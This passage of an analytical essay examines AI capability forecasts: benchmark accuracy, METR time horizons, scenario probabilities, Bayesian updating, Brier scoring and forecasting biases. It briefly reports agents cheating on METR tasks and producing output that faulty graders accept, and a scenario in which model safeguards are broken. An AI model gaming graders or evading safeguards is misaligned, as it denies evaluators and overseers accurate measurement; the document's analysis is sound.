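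The forecast for the best agents was fairly close. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the prediction. The forecast for agents with a bare-bones harness was too low by a wider margin, as the leading models scored about 74%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected an elaborate harness to add 33 points, but it added about seven, because models had learned to do much of what harnesses used to do for them. A forecast of only the top score would have missed this change, which matters a good deal to a company that can't afford specialists to set up its agents.

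*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was more aggressive. It predicted that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. A commenter in tdo's thread noted in August that the best SWE-bench score had risen from about 64% to about 75% since the scenario appeared, which was about half the predicted gain. In November, Opus 4.5 was still four points short of 85%. The best OSWorld score from Anthropic's models was about 61% in October. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their predictions and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

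Its time-horizon curve was further off. Another commenter in the thread read it as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, and the longest METR had published by the end of the year was about half an hour. One of the people working on the model replied that the original had a bug in how it sped up research, and posted corrected curves. In tdo's thread, he said the fix made the model match past data much better but made its prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse. The curves he posted included only runs of the model that produce superhuman programmers in 2027, so a mismatch between those curves and real results is stronger evidence against that future than against the model's full range of outcomes.

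*AI 2027* does worse in Naam's comparison with work inside companies. He finds that its original curve is 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. But METR's trend also fails badly by that standard, so the result reflects the gap between benchmarks and company work at least as much as the accuracy of *AI 2027*.

The forecasts erred in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, while the OECD's fastest scenario underestimated software horizons in early 2026. Most errors in the benchmark forecasts amounted to months of progress, not years. This supports using trends to forecast about a year ahead, but gives much less support for forecasting four years ahead. None of the forecasts is four years old yet, and *AI 2027*'s later events depend on AI speeding up research, which its 2025 benchmark figures barely test.

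### What to do when a benchmark wears out

A benchmark stops being useful when a higher score no longer means that an agent is better. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs whose fixes anyone can read online, so a model may have seen the answers in training. On other tests, the remaining failures come mostly from broken tasks. Agents became too capable for METR's longest tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

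A forecast can be impossible to score when the result depends on how cheating is counted. Cotra's median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She extended the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and then allowed for the faster recent pace. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is below that range if cheating counts as failure. It is above the range if cheating counts as success or if METR excludes those runs, and excluding them gives about 71 hours. Metavert reports that METR considers none of the three figures robust.

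Forecasters can write into the question what happens when a test no longer measures agents' ability reliably. They might specify that cheating counts as failure, that a figure beyond the test's range counts only as "at least 16 hours", and that a named successor replaces the test once the best agent reaches 90%. Scores that level off near a test's maximum should never count as evidence of a stall.

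When testers switch tests, they should run some older agents on both, so that people who combine old and new scores don't mistake the effect of the new test for a change in progress. METR changed its tasks in January and had results for the same models on both sets. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, horizons grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes on the old tasks, doubling every 6.2 months. On the new tasks they grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, doubling every 4.9 months. Because the models were the same, the faster pace came from the measurement. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

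Near the top of a scale, failures are more informative than successes. An agent that improves from 96% to 98% has halved its failures, which could halve the work of the person checking it. But if 5% of the tasks are broken, an agent that does everything right should score about 95%, and a higher score may mean that it has learned to produce whatever the faulty grader accepts. Someone therefore has to read the failures before trusting small differences between leading agents.

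Longer tests would remedy this, but they get expensive. Timing three people on one task that takes a working month costs about $52,000 at $100 an hour, and thirty such tasks cost about $1.6 million. Testers can instead ask experts to estimate the times, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but then the horizon partly measures the experts' guesses. An index that combines many benchmarks avoids some of the cost by linking easy tests to hard ones through models that took both. But converting such an index back into hours is risky, as the gap between Naam's 26.7 hours and OpenAI's 12 minutes shows.

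A test can also be too hard to show progress. In METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations, for example, the count of useful designs will stay at zero until an agent produces one, even if the designs improve every month. Reporting the designs' average score as well would show whether agents are getting closer.

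## Whether and how to give the scenarios probabilities

Calculations like the OECD's show what agents could do in 2030 if doubling times lengthen, hold steady or shrink, but not how likely each case is. Some analysts think nobody knows enough to say. Others think that refusing to give probabilities only hides them, because anyone who acts on a set of scenarios has to treat some as more likely than others.

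### The case against probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give the OECD's four scenarios no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict progress up to 2030, and agreed that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four, so probabilities would have implied more knowledge than they had. An official body also has to consider how people will use its figures. If it published 40% for one scenario and 10% for another, ministries might prepare only for the first, even if the second would do far more damage.

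Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can base a probability on thousands of past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate one from the laws of motion. Forecasters of extinction have no past cases and no such theory, so they rely on personal judgment. Nobody can check that judgment, because a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened.

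A result from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that surveys experts and tests forecasting methods, supports them. In 2023 the institute reported that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When respondents were asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

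The argument against giving probabilities is weaker for stall, parity and superhuman breadth. Tests in December 2030 would show whether each scenario had happened, and until then forecasters can build a record on closely related questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. None of the probabilities is likely to be as small as one in a million, where people's intuitions are worst. But superhuman breadth has no precedent, so a probability for it deserves less trust than one for parity.

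### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists have had the same argument. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, called them equally valid and gave them no probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that governments need to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide how much to spend on preventing it. If the experts didn't tell them, he said, they would guess, or assume that every scenario was equally likely.

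Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, and its emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They feared that probabilities based on expert opinion would hide real uncertainty behind an artificial consensus.

The later misreading of RCP8.5 showed that Schneider was right about how readers behave. Treating all scenarios as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, because each scenario's probability then depends on how many the writer included. A reader who does this gives the fastest of Lazar's three futures a 33% chance and the fastest of the OECD's four scenarios 25%.

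Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that some probabilities depend on what the reader does. A legislator who is considering a ban on capable agents can't use a probability of parity that includes a guess about whether the ban will pass. The forecaster can instead give two probabilities, one with the ban and one without.

Decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a student on a clerical course gains $60,000 over her career if the jobs survive and loses $40,000 in fees and time if agents take them. The course is worth taking on average only if the chance of agents taking the jobs is below 60%. A college that believes these figures and enrols her is acting as if the chance were below 60%.

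Conditional figures alone often aren't enough for a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust both figures, but even a government that accepts them can't tell whether the risk is closer to 2% or 10% without an estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

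On balance, analysts should give probabilities for capability scenarios that have a date and a test. They should publish each forecaster's numbers as well as the average, because an average of 40% could mean that everybody said 40% or that half said 5% and half said 75%.

### Choosing the weights

The scenarios have to exclude one another, and the forecaster has to add a residual category for all other futures. Under the definitions used here, the residual includes any outcome in which agents are qualified in, say, 50 of the 100 categories of computer work, so its probability could easily be large. Suppose a forecaster gives the residual 40% and thinks that, if one of the three named scenarios happens, the chances are 30% for stall, 50% for parity and 20% for superhuman breadth. Multiplying these by the remaining 60% gives overall probabilities of 18%, 30% and 12%, which add up to 100% with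 the residual.

People often find it hard to turn a feeling into a number. A common method is to offer the forecaster a choice between two bets that each pay $100. One pays if agents reach parity by December 2030, and the other pays if she draws a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls out of 100. If she prefers the urn, her probability for parity is below 30%, and the interviewer removes red balls until she no longer cares which bet she gets. Members of a group should write down their numbers before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone else's starting point. They can then exchange reasons and revise.

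For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) to give probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Participants also forecast economic growth, overall and in each scenario. The researchers checked that each person's probabilities added up to one and that the overall forecast was consistent with the conditional ones. For example, someone who expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the three scenarios can't expect 4% overall. They asked anyone who failed a check to reconsider, which changed the combined results only slightly.

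Groups should usually combine weights by taking the mean for each scenario, because the means always add up to one and the medians may not. For example, if three forecasters give stall, parity and breadth weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the median for each scenario is 0.3, so the medians add up to only 0.9.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem says how much a piece of evidence $E$ should change the weights. The new probability of a scenario $S_i$ is

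$$P(S_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S_i)\,P(S_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid S_j)\,P(S_j)}$$

where $P(E \mid S_i)$, the likelihood, is the chance of seeing that evidence if the scenario is the one unfolding. For simplicity, assume that the three scenarios cover everything. Suppose that in the first yearly test, in December 2027, agents turn out to be qualified in 17 categories. A forecaster judges that a result of 15 to 19 would have a 10% chance in a world heading for a stall, 60% in one heading for parity and 80% in one heading for superhuman breadth.

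| Scenario | Old weight | Likelihood | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Computer-use parity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Superhuman breadth | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.5, but they don't need to sum to 1 because each assumes a different scenario. Superhuman breadth fits the evidence best but remains less probable than parity because its prior probability was much lower. If 20 categories had qualified, the likelihood under stall would have been zero by definition, and no later evidence could have raised that scenario's probability above zero.

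The most common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the forecaster then reads a news report about the December test and treats it as new evidence, her probability of a stall falls from 6% to 1% even though she has learned nothing. Counting results on several benchmarks as independent evidence is a milder form of this mistake, because one improved model can raise all the scores at once.

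In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published an unusually large update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They started from METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their model simulates many possible paths of AI progress, and they kept only the paths that matched this figure. The median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in those paths was February 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

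This is Bayes' theorem applied by simulation, and it works only if the model is roughly right. Even the most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Evidence that surprising may mean the model is wrong, and the few simulated paths that fit it may not be a good guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and couldn't settle on an explanation. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the model alone.

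It does depend heavily on METR's assessment, which they call the biggest single influence on their forecasts. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the bottom of that range, the same conversion gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to say 60% next month, she should say 60% now. The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so we can check them for this. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again, and the large shift followed in November. All three revisions went in the same direction, but that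 would happen a quarter of the time by chance.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, scores a forecast once the outcome is known. For scenarios with forecast probabilities $p_i$, the score is

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the others. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. If agents reach parity, the updated forecast above scores

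$$(0.06 - 0)^2 + (0.61 - 1)^2 + (0.33 - 0)^2 \approx 0.26$$

compared with 0.38 for the original weights. A forecaster who gave each scenario a third would score 0.67. If agents stall instead, the update makes the score worse, at 1.36 compared with 0.78.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Take a single yes-or-no event that a forecaster thinks has probability $p$. If she reports $q$, she expects a squared error of

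$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

This expression has slope $2(q-p)$, so it is lowest when $q = p$. A rule that used the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome would reward exaggeration, because someone who believed 60% would do best by reporting 100%.

The rule also penalises leaving out the residual. Suppose that in 2030 agents are qualified in 50 categories, which fits none of the three scenarios. The original weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with nothing for the residual, score 1.38, while the forecaster who gave the residual 40% scores 0.50.

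One score is weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Forecasters should therefore also answer questions that will be resolved sooner, such as how many categories will have a qualified agent in December 2027. Each forecast needs a numerical probability, because the Brier rule can't score words such as "likely", which Lifland and colleagues use to describe the chance that their AI researcher will arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI surpassing top experts will arrive before 2028. The range presumably reflects differences among the authors, so each author's figure should be scored separately. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 65% has a squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.12 for a forecast of 35%.

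### Which forecasters have done well so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. A mathematician working with Claude solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

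Benjamin Todd took part in some of these forecasts and includes his own misses. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. But many of the questions depend on whether progress would keep to the faster pace that began around 2024. Someone who guessed wrong about that would miss nearly all of them, so a dozen misses may come from one large mistake.

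*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In July, as more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their estimate of actual progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* from 65% of the predicted pace to about 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

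### How detail and splitting distort judgment

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how added detail affects judgments of probability, using 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% (geometric mean) and the second group's averaged 0.47%, although an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

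A vivid story about superhuman agents can make readers too confident that the scenario will happen, so they should give their probability for its bare definition before they read the story. A story about a chip shortage, a market crash and an AI winter may likewise make them too confident in a stall.

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler studied what happens when a forecaster splits a category into parts. They asked Stanford students about the causes of death of a randomly chosen American. Students who estimated the share of deaths from natural causes gave an average of 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler explained this with a theory in which people judge descriptions, not the events behind them. The probability that someone assigns to $A$ when the alternative is $B$ is

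$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where $s$ is the support that each description brings to mind. Naming the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more prominent, so the parts together get more support than the whole.

Scenarios for agents are very prone to this effect. Suppose a forecaster gives a stall a 30% probability, parity 50% and breadth 20%. Someone then asks her separately about stalls caused by compounding errors, a shortage of electricity, weak training methods and a loss of investment, and she gives each 15%. Her probabilities now add up to 130%. Scaling them back to 100% still leaves the stall at 46%, so the distortion remains but is harder to see. An analyst can test for the effect by asking one group about the whole category and another about its parts. If the answers differ, the forecasters should discuss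 why, because the larger number may include a cause that the first group forgot.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked experts' predictions for many years, found similar effects when people made forecasts in their own fields. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. As they considered more ways each outcome could happen, they raised its probability, and the totals rose well above 100%. The effect was strongest among those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and normally forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one. Foxes could find something plausible in almost every scenario. Most of the dramatic changes they had imagined didn't happen, so the exercise made their forecasts less accurate.

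This is a serious problem for anyone who uses scenarios to produce probabilities. It matters less for people who use them to prepare, since an official who has imagined how a stall could happen may notice one sooner. It is probably safest to set the probabilities from short definitions and past trends, then write the detailed scenarios, and change a probability only if somebody can state a reason that came up during the writing.

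### What current forecasts actually ask

The best-known current forecasts concern different events, though they look decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers artificial general intelligence, Lifland and colleagues forecast what they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and Karger and colleagues asked about general progress by 2030.

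| Forecasters | Date | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | More than half the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists | 80%, with a median year of 2050 if it happens |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April and May 2026 | The same | 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it happens |
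| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | Which scenario a panel of experts would call the best match for AI in 2030 | Slow 38.6%, moderate 47.4%, rapid 14.0% |

The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if a majority agrees that AGI exists before 2100. The panel gave that condition an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. (This is approximate, since the product of two medians needn't be the median of the products.) The panel also gave a 75% chance by 2065 under the same condition, or about 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere around 2057.

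A date can also be a most likely year instead of a median. *AI 2027* now carries a note that 2027 was its writers' most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and less to each of many later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she gives a 55% chance to 2030 or later.

Karger and colleagues' weights add up to 100% partly because of the question's wording. Participants judged which scenario would be the "best overall match", so a future slower than the slow scenario counts as slow, and one faster than the rapid scenario counts as rapid. This leaves no probability for other futures, but it means the 14% for rapid is the probability that rapid will be the best match, not that everything in its description will come true. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of all freelance programming jobs that take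 a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can work in any home or factory. Superforecasters gave the three scenarios 45.0%, 42.4% and 12.6%, and the public gave 40.8%, 41.0% and 18.1%.

These categories don't correspond directly to stall, parity and breadth. The slow scenario isn't a stall, and if agents did all computer work flawlessly while robots still struggled to wash dishes, the outcome might fit either the moderate or the rapid scenario.

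In an earlier version of this question, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported, wrongly, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She would answer $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 24%. Someone who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 24% of panelists to choose that scenario anyway, would give the same answer. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem.

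Forecasters may interpret even a careful definition differently. In a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of faster AI research under several hypothetical conditions. Some participants seem to have understood the same conditions differently.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defines full automation as the point when machines *could* be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should come at nearly the same time. Most of the 69-year gap probably reflects the difference between thinking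 about tasks and thinking about whole jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to economic deployment, but the survey's definition doesn't require deployment.

Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's milestone is harder to reach, since it requires beating top experts at virtually everything, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it much sooner. Using the same performance standard for both forecasts would therefore widen the gap.

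Other differences narrow the gap between the forecasts. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour and convince most panelists, whereas a company could reach the other milestone with a system it keeps to itself. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, at least for their AI researcher. If meeting the panel's extra conditions takes another five years, and there is a 30% chance that a slowdown prevents the milestone in that time, Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% before 2028 becomes about 25% to 46% before 2033. These adjustments are generous, but even the lowest result is higher than the roughly 20% by 2039 that the panel's figures imply.

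Each group also describes its own milestone in two ways. Lifland and colleagues define theirs in one place as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and in another as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Agents could meet the first definition by being only as good as ordinary office workers, which is close to computer-use parity. The institute uses the 90th percentile in one description of AGI and "top human performance" in a footnote. Forecasters who relied on the harder wording would have given later dates.

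The panel would probably give earlier dates if it answered today. It answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and most of the year's mathematical results. Its median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. But the panel would have to move its dates by decades to agree with Kokotajlo, who had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 and moved his own forecast by only a year or two on the new evidence.

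Most of the remaining difference between the two groups is a real disagreement about whether faster AI research will soon give agents the abilities they lack. The groups' records suggest that the panel underestimates the pace of progress and the AI Futures Project somewhat overestimates it, so a reader might reasonably choose a probability between theirs. If AI still can't replace a leading company's researchers by the start of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed its development, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about 2027, though the panel's 2050 could still be much too late.

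## What an incomplete set of scenarios leaves out

A set of scenarios is exhaustive if one of them is bound to come true. Stall, computer-use parity and superhuman breadth are not exhaustive, because they leave out outcomes such as agents being qualified in 50 of the 100 categories of computer work in December 2030. Similarly, Hobbs and colleagues write that the OECD's four scenarios and eight variants are not "collectively exhaustive".

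### Changes of pace

Agents might improve quickly through 2027, qualify in 50 categories and then stop. Passenger aircraft speeds followed a similar path, rising rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelling off at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the sound barrier. Agents might instead manage only 10 categories by the end of 2029 and jump to 50 a year later. Both paths reach 50 categories by December 2030, but a student who started a clerical course in 2028 would graduate into a fairly settled job market in the first case and a collapsing one in the second.

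Some experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect slow progress until 2030 and human-level AI in later decades. A stall that lasts until 2030 would therefore be weak evidence about AI in 2040.

### Lopsided abilities

The OECD's variants change the balance of abilities within a scenario. One variant, Forgetful AI, scores one level below Progress Continues for memory, problem solving and social interaction. Agents with these abilities could probably process insurance claims, where the rules are the same every day, but would struggle to keep the books of a client whose preferences they had to learn. They might well qualify in far more than 20 but far fewer than 95 categories, which would put them in the residual, outside all the scenarios.

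Digital-Only AI loses a level in vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, but it could still meet the definition of parity, which covers only computer work. In Simple Robots, a variant of Progress Slows, robots learn to do multi-step tasks despite clutter and changing light. None of the three scenarios includes this progress, though it could matter more to a warehouse worker than anything they cover.

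The experts were also unsure whether general-purpose systems would prevail over specialised ones. If 95 different agents each qualified in one category, employers could automate nearly all computer work, but this would not count as parity, which requires a single agent. An analyst who studies employment might reasonably drop that requirement.

### Agents that don't use language models

People built agents long before language models existed. Toner and colleagues mention that in 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, demonstrated a metal mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error. Developers turned to language models because these models already contained a great deal of knowledge about the world, followed instructions in ordinary language and could draft plans.

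A different kind of system could replace language model agents. Some of the OECD's experts think that methods based on correlations will never produce real causal reasoning, which will take a new architecture. Others expect models that also learn from images and sensors to be enough. If a new kind of system replaced language model agents in 2029, a count restricted to those agents could show a stall while machines did most office work. Planning for unemployment therefore requires counting any system that does the work. A new architecture would also weaken Lazar's case that people can understand these futures in advance, because he expects future agents to resemble today's.

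### Law, markets and ownership

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows how much can vary while capability stays the same. Its five scenarios differ along six axes, each scored from 1 to 5. A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and the public can afford the best systems. The table covers four of the five scenarios.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
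|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In the fifth, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability and displacement are high, while security, cooperation and distribution are low.

AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, the law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs. Both futures are close to computer-use parity, so adding more capability levels to Lazar's set would not separate them. They differ in things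 the set doesn't measure, and a forecaster who ignores those differences will be too confident about how parity would affect employment, even if her residual is large.

The UK set has gaps too. Capabilities keep improving in all five scenarios, because even the lowest capability score describes AI well beyond that of mid-2026. The Government Office for Science lists continued improvement as a key finding, but the scenarios' agreement is not evidence for it, since they all assume it. The assumption has been right so far, as models have improved considerably since June. The lowest score also describes AI that cannot drive breakthroughs by itself, which is already out of date in mathematics. The set has no scenario with high capability and low adoption, though the office acknowledges that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could produce one.

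*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses only two axes: whether AI progresses quickly or gradually, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Its five scenarios include a plateau, a world run by a few large companies, and a takeoff in which AI improves itself. Each scenario has two endings. In one ending of Plateau, a giant training run disappoints and investors leave, but cheap, modest AI remains useful. In the other, the training run succeeds in 2027 and agents become reliable over long tasks. A research group then breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and hackers use the uncensored versions to attack small companies and local governments.

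Plateau allows for progress to stop and start again, a change of pace that Lazar's futures leave out, but this makes the scenario almost impossible to score. Someone who gives it a 20% chance could mean that progress stops or that it stops and restarts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a paper version of the same set of scenarios, concedes that the two axes lack precise definitions. The scenario's timetable, in which progress flattens out by late 2026, has also failed.

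Scenario writers choose axes based on what they want to know. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which draws on the views of company strategists, combines advances in AI with trends in talent.

### What the residual does to a forecast

In an earlier example, a forecaster put the overall chance of some harm at 18% by assuming that the three scenarios covered everything. Suppose she now gives the residual a probability of 0.2 and shrinks the other weights in proportion. The three scenarios then contribute $0.8 \times 18\%$, or 14.4%. If she has no idea how likely the harm is in the residual, the residual could add anything from nothing to 20 percentage points, so all she can say is that the overall chance lies between 14.4% and 34.4%. For a residual of probability $r$ and a forecast $F$ based on the listed scenarios alone,

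$$(1-r)F \;\le\; P(H) \;\le\; (1-r)F + r$$

so the range is always as wide as the residual is probable. The person who had forecast 42.5% would now say 34% to 54%. The two once disagreed by 24.5 points, but their ranges overlap slightly.

If the forecaster kept reporting 18%, she would be assuming that harm is exactly as likely in the residual as it is on average in the listed scenarios. She might make a weaker assumption, such as that harm is at least as likely in the residual as in a stall (5%) and at most as likely as in superhuman breadth (60%). That narrows the range to 15.4–26.4%. But it is still a judgment about futures she hasn't described, so she should state it.

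A residual also changes what forecasters can conclude when a scenario fails. Suppose a forecaster gives stall 18%, parity 30%, superhuman breadth 12% and the residual 40%. In December 2027 agents qualify in 25 categories, which rules out a stall by definition. If she learns nothing else from the test, she divides the remaining probabilities by 0.82, so parity rises to 37%, superhuman breadth to 15% and the residual to 49%. If she had left out the residual and scaled the other three scenarios to total 100%, parity would have risen from 50% to 71%, although agents were still 70 categories short of it.

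Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, a review for the US military, illustrate Bayes' theorem with three hypotheses: the enemy will attack one objective, attack another or stay in its defensive position. An analyst who finds strong evidence against both attacks would conclude that the enemy is staying put, even if it is retreating. The theorem in this form requires an exhaustive list of hypotheses, and they say exhaustiveness is "often obtained by fiat".

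Some conclusions survive an incomplete list. For any two scenarios,

$$\frac{P(S_1 \mid E)}{P(S_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S_1)}{P(E \mid S_2)} \times \frac{P(S_1)}{P(S_2)}$$

and the residual doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. In the earlier example of updating, a result of 17 qualified categories was six times as likely in a world heading for parity as in one heading for a stall. That moves the odds of parity against a stall from 5 to 3 up to 10 to 1, whatever the residual contains. The probability of parity itself is much less certain. For a forecaster who started with a 40% residual, it could be anywhere from 26% to 61%, depending on how likely the same result was in the futures she hadn't described.

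### How people overlook what is missing

A forecaster can allow for missing futures only if she notices that they are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment from 1978 in which the three psychologists tested whether people notice such omissions. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Participants estimated how often each of several problems keeps a car from starting. One group saw six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed.

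People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". When the researchers removed those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%. It rose to only 14%, while the battery's share went from 26% to 43%. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing, people gave "all other problems" 22.7%, when it should have received 61.1%.

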